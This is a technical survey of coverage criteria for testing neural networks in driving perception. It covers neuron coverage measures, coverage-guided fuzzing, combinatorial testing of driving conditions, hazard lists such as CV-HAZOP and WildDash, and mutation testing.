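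Later criteria measure more than whether a neuron was active. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject and describes several families of criteria.

One family, from a 2018 tool called DeepGauge, first records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. K-multisection neuron coverage divides that range into k equal sections and measures how many of them the tests reach:

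KMNC(T) = sections reached, summed over all neurons / (k × |N|)

If N1 ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the toy pictures' outputs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 fall in three of its four sections. This criterion distinguishes the first two pictures, which neuron coverage treats as equivalent.

Neuron boundary coverage looks outside the training range instead:

NBC(T) = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × |N|)

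If N3's output never exceeded 0.8 in training, a picture taken straight into the sun might raise it to 0.9, which is in N3's upper region. The toy neurons can't output less than zero, so no input can produce an output below a training range that starts at zero. Full boundary coverage is then impossible, and 50% may be the highest score any test set can reach.

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC in 2018. They treat the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. In the strictest version, sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if the first neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron switches too:

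SSC(T) = pairs covered / all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

If the toy network has another neuron, P = max(0, N1 + N2 − 0.3), the pictures (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) cover the pair N1 and P. From the first picture to the second, N1 falls from 0.4 to 0, the other three stay at 0, and P switches off. Three more versions count large changes in value as well as switches. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each already have a million pairs to cover.

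Surprise coverage compares test inputs with the training data. For each input, the tester reads the outputs of one layer as a list of numbers, called a latent vector. In the distance-based version, dist_a is the distance from this vector to that of the nearest training example in the class the network predicted. Then dist_b is the distance from that training example to its nearest neighbour in any other class:

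surprise = dist_a / dist_b

With distances of 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5. The tester divides the interval from 0 to an upper limit into k buckets and counts how many contain at least one test input:

SC(T) = buckets reached / k

If the range from 0 to an upper limit of 2 is divided into ten equal buckets, a surprise of 0.5 falls into the third. A likelihood-based version uses −log f(x), where f estimates how common such vectors are in the training data. A third version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each class normally spreads in each direction. The idea behind all three is that a good test set should range from familiar inputs to very unusual ones.

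### A score that can fall

Thresholds, sections and buckets all discard detail. Yuan and colleagues proposed a criterion without them in 2023, called NeuraL Coverage (NLC). It measures how widely the outputs in a layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

NLC_l = (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

where cov is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the test set, or the variance if i and j are the same. The total is the sum over all layers. Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a good criterion, such as describing continuous outputs and having no settings to choose, and only NLC met them all.

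Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that NLC lacks a more basic property. If a test set Y contains every test in X, then its coverage must be at least as high:

X ⊆ Y implies f(X) ≤ f(Y)

Coverage records what the tests have exercised, so adding a test can't lower it. Without this property, a team could raise its coverage by deleting tests, and adding an image on which the network misses a pedestrian could lower it.

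This can happen with NLC. Suppose two inputs give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. If the tester adds inputs with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance becomes

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

Yuan and colleagues knew of the problem and kept an input only if it raised the score. But the final score then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, they raise the score to 25, and +10 and −10 then raise it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, they raise the score to 100, and the method discards +5 and −5.

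Kim and colleagues measured this effect for three image classifiers on two data sets, with 20 random orders each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the difference was between 7.46% and 10.42%. The last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case, so the criterion mostly measures that layer even though it is meant to represent all of them.

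NLC has no upper limit either, so a tester can't tell how much remains to be covered. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still help an automatic generator choose between inputs. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped introduce a rival criterion, surprise coverage, so they may not be neutral, but readers can check their arithmetic for themselves.

### Letting coverage choose the tests

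In coverage-guided fuzzing, coverage decides which randomly altered inputs are worth altering further. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, used the following procedure for image classifiers:

1. Put all the test images that the network classifies correctly into a queue. These are the seeds.
2. Take an image from the queue and alter it, for example with fog, rain, blur or a change in brightness.
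3. Run the network on the altered image and calculate coverage.
4. If the network now gives the wrong class, store the image as a failure.
5. If the class is still right and coverage has risen, put the altered image into the queue. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat, in this study up to 15,000 times.

For example, the fuzzer might add light fog to a photograph of a 50 km/h sign. The network still classifies the sign correctly, but some neurons respond in a new way, so the fuzzer keeps the foggy picture in its queue. Later the fuzzer darkens that picture, and the network misclassifies the sign as 80 km/h. The oracle is a metamorphic relation, which states that the altered picture should have the same class as the original.

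Guo and colleagues report that, in a study by Riccio and others, automatic generators often produced images that no longer matched their original labels.

Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria and three ways of choosing seeds on four data sets: handwritten digits, house numbers, German traffic signs and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals. Latent space class dispersion (LSCD), one of the seven criteria, is the average distance of the test inputs' latent vectors from the centre of their class in the training data. The table gives the running times, averaged over the four data sets, and the coverage of the resulting failures on CIFAR-100.

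| Criterion that guided the fuzzer | Average running time | Neuron coverage, CIFAR-100 | K-multisection coverage, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test images) | – | 44.9% | 61.9% |
| Neuron coverage | 18.6 hours | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| K-multisection coverage | 52.5 hours | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 2.5 hours | 65.6% | 78.9% |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 2.5 hours | 62.4% | 75.4% |
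| LSCD | 2.1 hours | 66.2% | 79.8% |

The criteria differ far more in computing time than in effect. K-multisection coverage is slow because the fuzzer must track 1,500 sections for every neuron. The last three criteria use only the latent vectors from the final layer, so Vekariya and colleagues recommend them when computing time is limited.

The table also gives reason to doubt that the guidance achieved much. On all four data sets, the fuzzer guided by neuron coverage ended with lower neuron coverage than the one guided by LSCD. The study included no run that kept altered images at random, so it can't show how many failures fog, blur and darkness would have produced without guidance.

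LSCD also has the weakness that Kim and colleagues criticised in NLC. It is an average, so a new test close to its class centre lowers the score, and the score has no upper limit. The fuzzer avoids the first problem by comparing each altered image with its parent instead of tracking a total. LSCD can therefore guide the search, but it can't be used to decide when to stop.

The choice of seeds made a clearer difference than the coverage criterion. TensorFuzz, an older method that favours recently altered images, found failures from 7% of the seeds. DeepHunter, which becomes less likely to select an image each time it alters that image, used 65%. A new method that limits how often the fuzzer may alter descendants of the same seed used 78%.

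Vekariya and colleagues then retrained the networks on the failures and tested them on failures found under other criteria. Average accuracy on these rose from 2.8% to 80.4%. Accuracy on the original test images changed little; the paper gives the largest loss as 2.35 percentage points in one place and about 3.1 in another. Retraining on TensorFuzz's failures, however, lowered accuracy on the original images by 21 points on average, perhaps because those failures came from so few seeds.

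Neither test of the retrained networks was fully independent, and new photographs would be a harder test. All the failures were altered copies of test images, so retraining had already exposed the networks to versions of many of the pictures in both tests. The kinds of alteration were also the same in retraining and testing, as in the retraining experiment by Tian and colleagues.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

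A test set with 10,000 pictures activates more neurons than one with 100, and it also contains more misclassified pictures. Coverage and the number of failures therefore both rise with the size of the set, even if higher coverage does not itself help find failures. A useful comparison has to use test sets of the same size.

Guo and colleagues summarise 19 empirical studies published from 2019 to May 2025, and the results for the early neuron-based criteria are mostly discouraging. In 2019, Li and others found no significant correlation between these criteria and the misclassification rate on natural images. Earlier successes came largely from using adversarial examples, which cause failures whether or not anyone measures coverage, because they are images with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network.

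In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage tended to rise with the number of failures, but the neuron-based criteria did not. Wang and colleagues found a similar result for natural errors the same year. In 2020, Jahangirova and colleagues found that another approach, deliberately building faulty copies of a network, responded more strongly to failures than either neuron coverage or surprise did.

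Maximising coverage can make tests worse. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and others showed in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage may produce less natural images and sometimes correlated negatively with fault detection. An optimiser can probably activate a rare neuron more easily with a strange texture than with a realistic street scene.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether high coverage indicates a robust network, one whose output stays correct under small changes to the input. It reported only a limited correlation between the two. As Guo and colleagues describe the study, it compared coverage on the original test set with mathematical estimates of robustness, and compared both again after retraining.

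Yan and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter with a method that uses the network's gradients to find pixel changes that mislead it. The gradient method found more failures, and adding inputs that raised coverage did not reliably make the network more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the first result with more data sets and networks. However, retraining on the gradient method's failures did not fix those found by coverage-guided fuzzing. The two methods therefore find different faults, so a team concerned with fog and blur can't replace the fuzzer with the gradient method.

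There is better evidence that coverage reflects variety. Tian and colleagues found that neuron coverage in steering networks changed with the predicted angle and differed between left and right turns. This shows that different outputs involve different neurons, but it does not show that a test set with higher coverage finds more errors.

In *NPC* (2022), the measure is the number of different paths that important neurons form through the layers. The study compared it with output impartiality, which is high when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes:

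impartiality = −Σ p_c log p_c / log |C|

Here p_c is the share of predictions in class c and |C| is the number of classes. With two classes, an even split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores about 0.47. For test sets of 500 inputs, path coverage and impartiality were strongly positively correlated in every network, but for sets of 100 some correlations were negative. Yan and colleagues also found in 2024 that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rise with the number of classes in the test set, especially when that number is small.

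A tester could get the same information by counting classes, if the images have labels. Without labels, unusually low coverage might be a useful sign that a new set of recordings lacks variety, but high coverage is not a good reason to stop testing.

Kim and colleagues add that a test set can reveal faults well and still have low coverage if it contains only unusual cases. The FuzzInsight results fit this. The original traffic-sign images reached 84.7% of the buckets for distance-based surprise, although the network classified 99.7% of them correctly. The sets of failures reached only 45% to 61%, probably because they contained few of the familiar inputs needed to fill the lower buckets.

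A team with a limited labelling budget can instead label the images about which the network is least certain. Guo and colleagues report two comparisons, from 2021 and 2022, in which uncertainty measures worked better than coverage for choosing images. In the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, distance-based surprise did better than uncertainty. So surprise may be worth calculating even if the percentage of covered buckets isn't.

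### From single labels to whole scenes

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 64 used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 48 used CIFAR-10, and nine used the Udacity driving videos. LeNet, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s, appears in 50 of the papers. An MNIST picture has 784 pixel values, while the camera at the pedestrian crossing delivers about 3.7 million.

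The traffic-sign experiment is closer to driving, but its network receives a picture of one sign and only has to name it. A detector must also find the sign, or the pedestrian, among everything else in a street scene. Vekariya and colleagues leave to future work 3D object detection and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They point out that the latent vectors of such networks are more complex and that testers first need better ways to calculate coverage from them.

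Counting neurons in a detector is not straightforward, because each filter searches the whole image for the same pattern and produces an output for every position. If a tester averages these outputs and treats the filter as one neuron, a small pedestrian at the edge of the image hardly affects the result. If the tester treats every position as a separate neuron, there may be millions of them, and a pedestrian who moves a few pixels to the left can raise coverage without presenting the network with anything new.

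Surprise coverage has a different problem because its distance-based formula needs one predicted class for each input, and a street scene may contain five cars, two cyclists and a child. A tester could calculate surprise separately for each box the detector returns. But if the detector missed the child, she would have no box and would contribute nothing to the score unless a label showed where she was.

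## Coverage of driving conditions

Testers can also measure coverage by the conditions in the test scenes rather than by activity inside the network. They list the conditions that matter, such as the weather, the light and the type of road user, and count the combinations that occur in the test set. If no picture shows a child on a wet road at night, they know to look for one, whereas they can seldom tell what picture would activate an idle neuron.

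Street conditions vary in too many ways for any test set to contain every combination. Combinatorial testing, which software engineers developed for programs with many settings, requires only that the tests include every combination of values for any two conditions, or any three.

### All pairs instead of all combinations

Each condition is a parameter with a short list of values. Three parameters with two values each give eight possible scenes, but four scenes are enough to include every pair of values.

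| Test | Light | Road | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Adult |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Child |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Child |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Adult |

Night and wet occur together in test 4, dry and child in test 3, and so on for all 12 pairs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the corresponding measure, t-wise coverage, for a test set T:

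coverage_t(T) = valid combinations of t values that occur in T / all valid combinations of t values

Tests 1 and 2 alone contain six of the 12 pairs, so their pairwise coverage is 50%. The word "valid" excludes combinations that can't occur.

The number of tests grows slowly because each test contains many pairs at once. A test with 10 parameters contains 45 pairs, and one with 100 parameters contains 4,950. A calculation with random tests shows the effect. If all n parameters have two values, a random test contains any given pair of values with probability 1/4, so after N tests the expected number of missing pairs is

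4 × n(n − 1)/2 × (3/4)^N

If each parameter of a scene has two possible values and tests are chosen at random, the expected number of untested pairs of values falls below one after 19 tests for 10 parameters and after 35 tests for 100, while the number of possible scenes rises from 1,024 to about 10^30. The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and carefully chosen tests reduce it further. The number of tests rises much faster with the number of values per parameter and with t, the number of parameters in each combination to be covered.

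*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists PICT and ACTS among several programs that choose combinatorial tests automatically, and says that the order of the tests matters when a team has time to run only some of them.

### A junction described by ten parameters

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), applied the method at Bosch to a Euro NCAP scenario. A child crosses the road illegally in front of an approaching car, at a junction with traffic lights. They described the scene with ten parameters:

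- time of day (4 values)
- haze or fog (2)
- street condition (5)
- sky (3)
- rain (2)
- reflections on the road (2)
- shadows on the road (2)
- adult or child (2)
- pedestrian, jogger or cyclist (3)
- low or high contrast with the background (2)

Multiplying these numbers gives 11,520 possible scenes. Gladisch and colleagues then added, mainly as an illustration, the constraint that a wet or icy street always has reflections. This rules out two of the five street conditions in the half of the scenes without reflections, which removes 11,520 × 1/2 × 2/5 = 2,304 scenes and leaves 9,216.

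PICT covered all the valid pairs with 21 tests. At least 20 were needed, because the five street conditions and four times of day form 20 pairs and each test can contain only one of them.

| Values combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

The team already had eight scenarios from an earlier simulation study, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5%). Starting from these, PICT generated 15 more to cover the remaining pairs. The total of 23 is slightly more than the 21 tests PICT generated from scratch, but the team could keep its old scenarios and their results.

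Gladisch and colleagues also drew tests at random to imitate unplanned data collection, repeating this 100 times for each number of tests. With 21 random tests, about 28.5 pairs were missing on average, so coverage was about 91%. With 50 tests, about 3.2 pairs were missing, and with 100, usually none were, though sometimes one or two were. Random collection therefore covers most pairs quickly but needs many more tests to cover the last few. Real driving would probably cover fewer pairs in the same number of tests, because the random draws made an icy street as likely as a dry one.

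Each of these tests is only a description, such as "night, icy, child, low contrast". Somebody still has to find, record or render a matching image and label it.

### Pairs in public data sets

The same count can show what an existing data set lacks. Cityscapes has no detailed labels for conditions, so Gladisch and colleagues used its pixel labels. They turned each of 34 classes, such as "tunnel" or "bicycle", into a yes/no parameter for whether the class appeared in an image, with a threshold of 50 pixels. They did the same with 38 classes in A2D2, a larger data set from the car maker Audi.

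| Data set | Images | Pairs to cover | Pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training set | 2,307 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation set | 464 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| A2D2 | 10,557 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Most of the gap in the Cityscapes training set is an artefact of three labels that never change: part of the camera car, the area outside the region of interest, and number plates. A yes/no label that never changes lacks half its pairs with each of the other 31 labels. These three account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and coverage would be about 98% without them. The gap in the validation set is more useful to know about, because the set contains no tunnels and testing on it therefore can't reveal errors in them.

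A high score can also mislead. PICT needs only 13 tests to cover all 2,244 pairs, so 13 well-chosen images would score higher on this criterion than the 2,307 real ones. The score also depends on which parameters the tester counts. The 34 parameters do not include weather or lighting, both of which *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) describes as very uniform in Cityscapes.

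### Where the parameters come from

Experts usually draw up the list of driving conditions. At Bosch, traffic specialists and vision specialists worked on separate tables, which a program then combined. ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, provides a general taxonomy for describing an operational design domain (ODD). However, a description of roads and weather may not include things that confuse a camera, such as a reflection in a shop window.

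Vision researchers borrowed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find such problems. The chemical company ICI developed it in the early 1970s to examine chemical plants. A team with different specialities combines a guide word with a parameter of one item in the plant to describe a deviation, then works out what that deviation would mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, with flow as the parameter and "too much" as the guide word. The guide words lead the team to consider deviations it would otherwise miss.

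Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the HAZOP method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). They traced how information travels from a scene to the program. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets objects and reaches the observer, here the camera's lens and electronics. An algorithm then interprets the image. Information can be lost at any of these locations, so they gave each one its own parameters and applied the guide words to them.

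| Location and parameter | Guide word | Deviation | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Overexposed objects |
| Object, texture | No | The surface is uniform | Nothing for the algorithm to match |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is near the camera | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
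| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses them with each other |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is too short | Lost detail in dark areas |

The study paired each of 52 parameters with each of 17 guide words, which made 884 combinations. At least three researchers worked through each location and then compared their answers. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several. After a year, the team had 947 entries.

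### What tests built from the hazard list found

Zendel and colleagues first used the list to examine three data sets for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the images from two cameras. Six experts judged that 289 of the 947 entries were relevant and could be checked in the images. They found 76 of these hazards in KITTI's street scenes, and 34 and 57 in two sets of indoor photographs. All three sets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

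To check whether the hazards affected accuracy, the researchers then outlined the affected areas and ran six stereo algorithms, none of which was a neural network. The share of wrong pixels inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the share in the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions gave much the same error as the whole image, so the size of the areas didn't explain the difference. The results for KITTI were erratic because the laser scanner that supplied its ground truth also measures dark and reflective surfaces poorly. Only 37% of the pixels in KITTI's outlined areas had a reference value.

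To survey stereo data sets, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) reduced the general list to 117 specific hazards and found 48 of them in the popular data sets it searched. The missing hazards included dried mud on a lens, a crack across the lens, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves obscuring the scene. In every data set, images with hazards were more often among the difficult ones.

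In *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues then built a test set around the hazards. They chose 141 dashcam images for testing networks that assign a class to every pixel. They added 15 images, including an aquarium and an upside-down street, in which a network should mark unknown content as invalid. They wanted a result for every hazard but could not find enough images, so they merged the hazards into ten groups, such as blur, underexposure and particles in the air. They rated each group as absent, low or high in each image.

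The WildDash leaderboard calculates the impact of a hazard from a network's scores on the images with each rating:

impact = min(score_low, score_high) / max(score_none, score_low) − 1

If a network scores 0.60 without blur, 0.57 with a little and 0.42 with a lot, the impact of blur is 0.42/0.60 − 1, or −30%.

WildDash2, which Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues presented in 2022, contains 5,032 images from more than 150 countries. They used it to test two networks that outline and classify the objects in a scene. One was trained on Mapillary Vistas, a data set of mostly clear daytime scenes, and the other on both Mapillary Vistas and WildDash2 images.

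| Hazard group | Trained on Vistas | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Covered or altered road surface | −46.6% | −21.0% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | −30.0% | −14.8% |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | −28.7% | −26.3% |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | −11.0% |
| Blur | −22.6% | −15.5% |
| Lens distortion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Extra training data roughly halved the effects of covered roads and particles, but hardly reduced the effect of the windscreen. For the second network, the figures for particles and blur just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

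Only 0.1% of the images, or about five, have strong distortion, so the zero for distortion doesn't show that it is harmless. The impacts also come from comparing different scenes. A snow-covered road is probably in a different country and in dimmer light than a clear one, so part of the −46.6% may come from something other than the snow.

### Coverage in learned features

Some researchers find the parameters with a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. For pictures of handwritten digits, one number might correspond to the thickness of the stroke.

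*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides the range of each number describing an image into k equally probable sections. A test set achieves full coverage if it contains an image for every combination of sections. With κ numbers there are k^κ combinations, so eight numbers with three sections each make 6,561. Covering only the combinations for each pair of numbers reduces this to 252. *TEASMA* (2023) describes Input Distribution Coverage, a method by Dola and colleagues that also counts combinations of a few numbers at a time and gives no credit for images unlike those the system was built for.

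This saves the experts' work and needs no labels for weather or clothing. But nobody controls which features the autoencoder learns, so an empty cell may not correspond to anything a person can photograph. Street scenes make this harder because sky, road and buildings fill most of the picture, and the few numbers available will probably describe them rather than a pedestrian 50 m away. If the training images contained no snow, the autoencoder may have no number that represents it.

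### Measuring data sets against the operational design domain

Recent work has returned to describing driving conditions in terms people can name. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses a six-layer model of the vehicle's surroundings, together with the vehicle's own capabilities, to compare urban data sets and plan new recordings that fill their gaps. Some parts of the operational design domain are harder to determine from existing data than others. For example, images rarely show how slippery the road is.

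Labelling thousands of images by hand for a dozen conditions is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues trained a classifier to rate the ten hazard groups. Its accuracy for unusual vehicles and clothing was 94.4%, but about 94% of WildDash2 images have no such hazard, so a program that always output "none" would be about as accurate on images with the same mix. Its accuracy for blur was 53.0%. Newer models may do better, and *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to recognise ODD conditions without special training.

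A percentage of cells also gives common and very rare conditions equal weight. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues for describing the ODD with probabilities, so that a team could also estimate what share of expected driving its tests represent. But a child on an icy road at night adds almost nothing to that share and may still matter a great deal for safety. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) therefore distributes test effort according to the risk in each part of a finely divided ODD, on the grounds that full coverage isn't feasible.

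### What a filled cell is worth

A cell counts as covered once it contains one image. In the Bosch example, 21 tests cover the 20 combinations of street condition and time of day, so 19 combinations occur in exactly one test. The network might detect the child in the only image of an icy evening but miss her in a different coat or two metres further left. After one success in one independent test, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%.

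Gladisch and colleagues say they care about each individual test rather than an average. That is reasonable for a failed test, because even one undetected child in a valid image is worth investigating, but it is less convincing for a passed one. In their 2017 paper, Zendel and colleagues accept that one image per hazard isn't enough for representative statistics. They recommend series of images that become gradually harder, so that testers can find the point where an algorithm fails.

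When a test fails, the tester still has to find the cause. One test in the Bosch example contains 45 pairs of values, any of which might be responsible. The tester can set aside the pairs that also occur in passed tests, although a single pass doesn't fully rule out a pair, and then change the remaining factors one at a time in a simulator.

The tester also chooses the boundaries of the cells, because combinatorial testing requires continuous quantities to be divided into steps. A sun 5° above the horizon and a midday sun may both count as "day". *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of networks that answer questions about pictures, points out that the choice of factors determines what a covering set guarantees. Suppose a tester describes the weather by its kind (three values) and strength (four values), and the clutter in the street in the same way. If weather and clutter each count as one parameter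 with 12 values, 100% pairwise coverage takes 144 tests. If kind and strength are separate parameters, making four in total, 16 tests are enough for 100% pairwise coverage, but they leave out most of the 144 combinations of weather and clutter.

### How many factors a failure involves

Testing pairs or triples of values makes sense if failures depend on only a few of them, and there is good evidence that failures in conventional software usually do. Gladisch and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical software, and *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that combinations of two to four inputs are enough to find more than 90% of software failures.

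It is much less clear that this applies to a neural network. In a program, a fault often depends on an explicit condition such as "if the road is wet and it is night". A network adds up many small influences, and an error may occur only when several of them are present at once.

Suppose a detector reports any pedestrian it detects with confidence above 0.5, and its confidence in one pedestrian is 0.9 in good conditions. Low sun, a wet road, a dark coat and a van that hides her legs each reduce it by 0.12. With any three of these conditions, the confidence is 0.54 and the detector reports her, but with all four it falls to 0.42 and the detector misses her. The eight scenes in which exactly one or three of the conditions apply include every combination of present and absent for any three conditions. Testing on them therefore gives 100% three-way coverage, but the detector passes all eight and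 the failure goes unnoticed.

Experiments in simulation also suggest that factors act together. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes work in which researchers moved a pedestrian around a scene in the CARLA simulator and measured how well a network marked her pixels. The network generally did better when she was closer, but the results weren't symmetrical, so something besides distance affected them. The article warns that a low score for one feature may actually come from a mixture of location, contrast and occlusion.

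One response is to increase t. In the Bosch example, covering every combination of four values takes 210 tests and covering every combination of five takes 544, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with labelled photographs. *Requirements-driven Test Generation* notes that testers typically use such test sets alongside other methods, such as random sampling, because a fault may involve more than t factors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that a data set with greater combinatorial coverage produced a better model. This is some evidence for collecting varied data, but it does not show how many factors a typical perception failure involves.

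### Conditions that are not on the list

Coverage counts only the listed conditions, so leaving a condition off the list doesn't lower the score. For example, a test set can reach 100% coverage without including any firefighters if clothing isn't one of the parameters.

De Gelder and colleagues introduced a measure that addresses part of this problem. They calculate how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover and how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenarios (*What Did I Learn?*, 2025). If 20 out of 1,000 recorded situations fit no category, the catalogue needs more categories. This works for a strange manoeuvre but is less likely to work for the firefighter, who fits "adult, pedestrian, day".

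The usual response is to keep adding to the list. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did not consider their hazard list final and planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) reports that the list had about 1,500 entries by late 2018.

Gladisch and colleagues applied pairwise coverage to a model of roads and lanes with 15 parameters and 1.8 trillion possible states. They covered every pair of parameter values with 420 tests. When they added road friction as a parameter with four values, they needed 63 new tests if all the old ones had used normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random. A team that varies more conditions than its model requires may therefore have already covered a new parameter by the time it adds that parameter to the model, although someone still has to label the parameter's values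 in the old tests.

Long lists of hazards are harder to combine than roads and lanes. The 289 stereo hazards form 41,616 pairs, and *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns of a combinatorial explosion when testers try to cover such a catalogue systematically. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by putting many combinations into each one, but an image with glare, fog, mud on the lens and motion blur might have nothing left to detect. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes two ways to reduce the work, both of which depend on expert judgement. One, k-projection coverage, uses domain knowledge to limit the combinations. The other, used in a lane-detection study, is to pick out the key factors before generating any tests.

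### Pictures that are hard to take

Some empty cells describe scenes that cannot exist, and the tester should exclude them with a constraint. Every constraint removes cells from the denominator of the coverage score, so a wrong one raises the score and hides a real gap.

Other scenes exist but are rare or dangerous to stage, such as a child crossing an icy road in front of a car. Even a deliberate search through dashcam videos from around the world for WildDash2 found hardly any strong lens distortion and few unusual vehicles or people. Rain was also difficult, because in many still images the drops are either not visible or cover the windscreen. Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues had added distortion artificially in the first WildDash, but they decided to keep WildDash2 entirely real.

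Other researchers fill such cells with synthetic images, which a simulator can render or a text-to-image model can generate from a written description. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) inserts one value for each condition into a sentence template, generates images from the sentence and checks whether a classifier fails on them. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the method can use combinatorial testing to choose among them.

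Synthetic images fill a cell in the table, but *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) cautions that simulated data must be validated against real data. There may be no real images of a child on an icy road at night to compare with. A team can at least validate the image generator on neighbouring cells, such as an adult on the same icy road, and report separately how much of its coverage comes from synthetic images.

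## Deliberately introduced faults

A filled cell in a coverage table shows that a test exists, but not whether it would expose a faulty network. In mutation testing, a method from software engineering, engineers check this by deliberately introducing a fault and running the tests. In fault injection, which comes from hardware dependability, they test the system itself by disturbing it while it runs, for example by corrupting a value in its memory, to find out whether it tolerates the fault. An unnoticed fault is therefore a good result in fault injection but a bad one in mutation testing, where it means the tests are too weak.

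### How mutants grade a test set

A driving program might contain the rule "brake if A and (B or C)", where B means that the gap is under 20 m. A mutation tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. It might replace "or" with "and", or 20 m with 21 m. If a test gives a different result on a mutant than on the original, the test has killed the mutant.

mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

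If the tests only use gaps of 10 m and 40 m, the 21 m mutant survives, and the tester knows to add a gap of 20.5 m at low speed. Some mutants, such as one that checks "C or B", can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. Testers should leave these out of the score, but no program can identify all of them.

The mutation score is useful only if tests that catch small artificial faults also catch real ones, a relationship software engineers call the coupling effect. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite strong evidence for it in conventional software, including a study at Google. That evidence doesn't necessarily apply to neural networks, because most of their faults aren't located in a line of code.

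### Mutants of a neural network

| What changes | Examples | Retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing examples of a rare class, added noise | Yes |
| Training program | A lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights), fewer passes through the data, a missing layer | Yes |
| Weights of the trained network | Random noise on some weights, shuffled weights | No |
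| Neurons or layers of the trained network | A neuron fixed at zero, two neurons swapped, a layer removed or duplicated | No |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, introduced many of these changes and tried them on handwritten digits and the small pictures of CIFAR-10. They found that a large test set kills almost any mutant, since one wrong answer is enough, so they counted classes instead:

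score = classes killed, summed over all mutants / (number of mutants × number of classes)

If a test set kills seven of ten classes in one mutant and four in another, it scores 11/20, or 55%.

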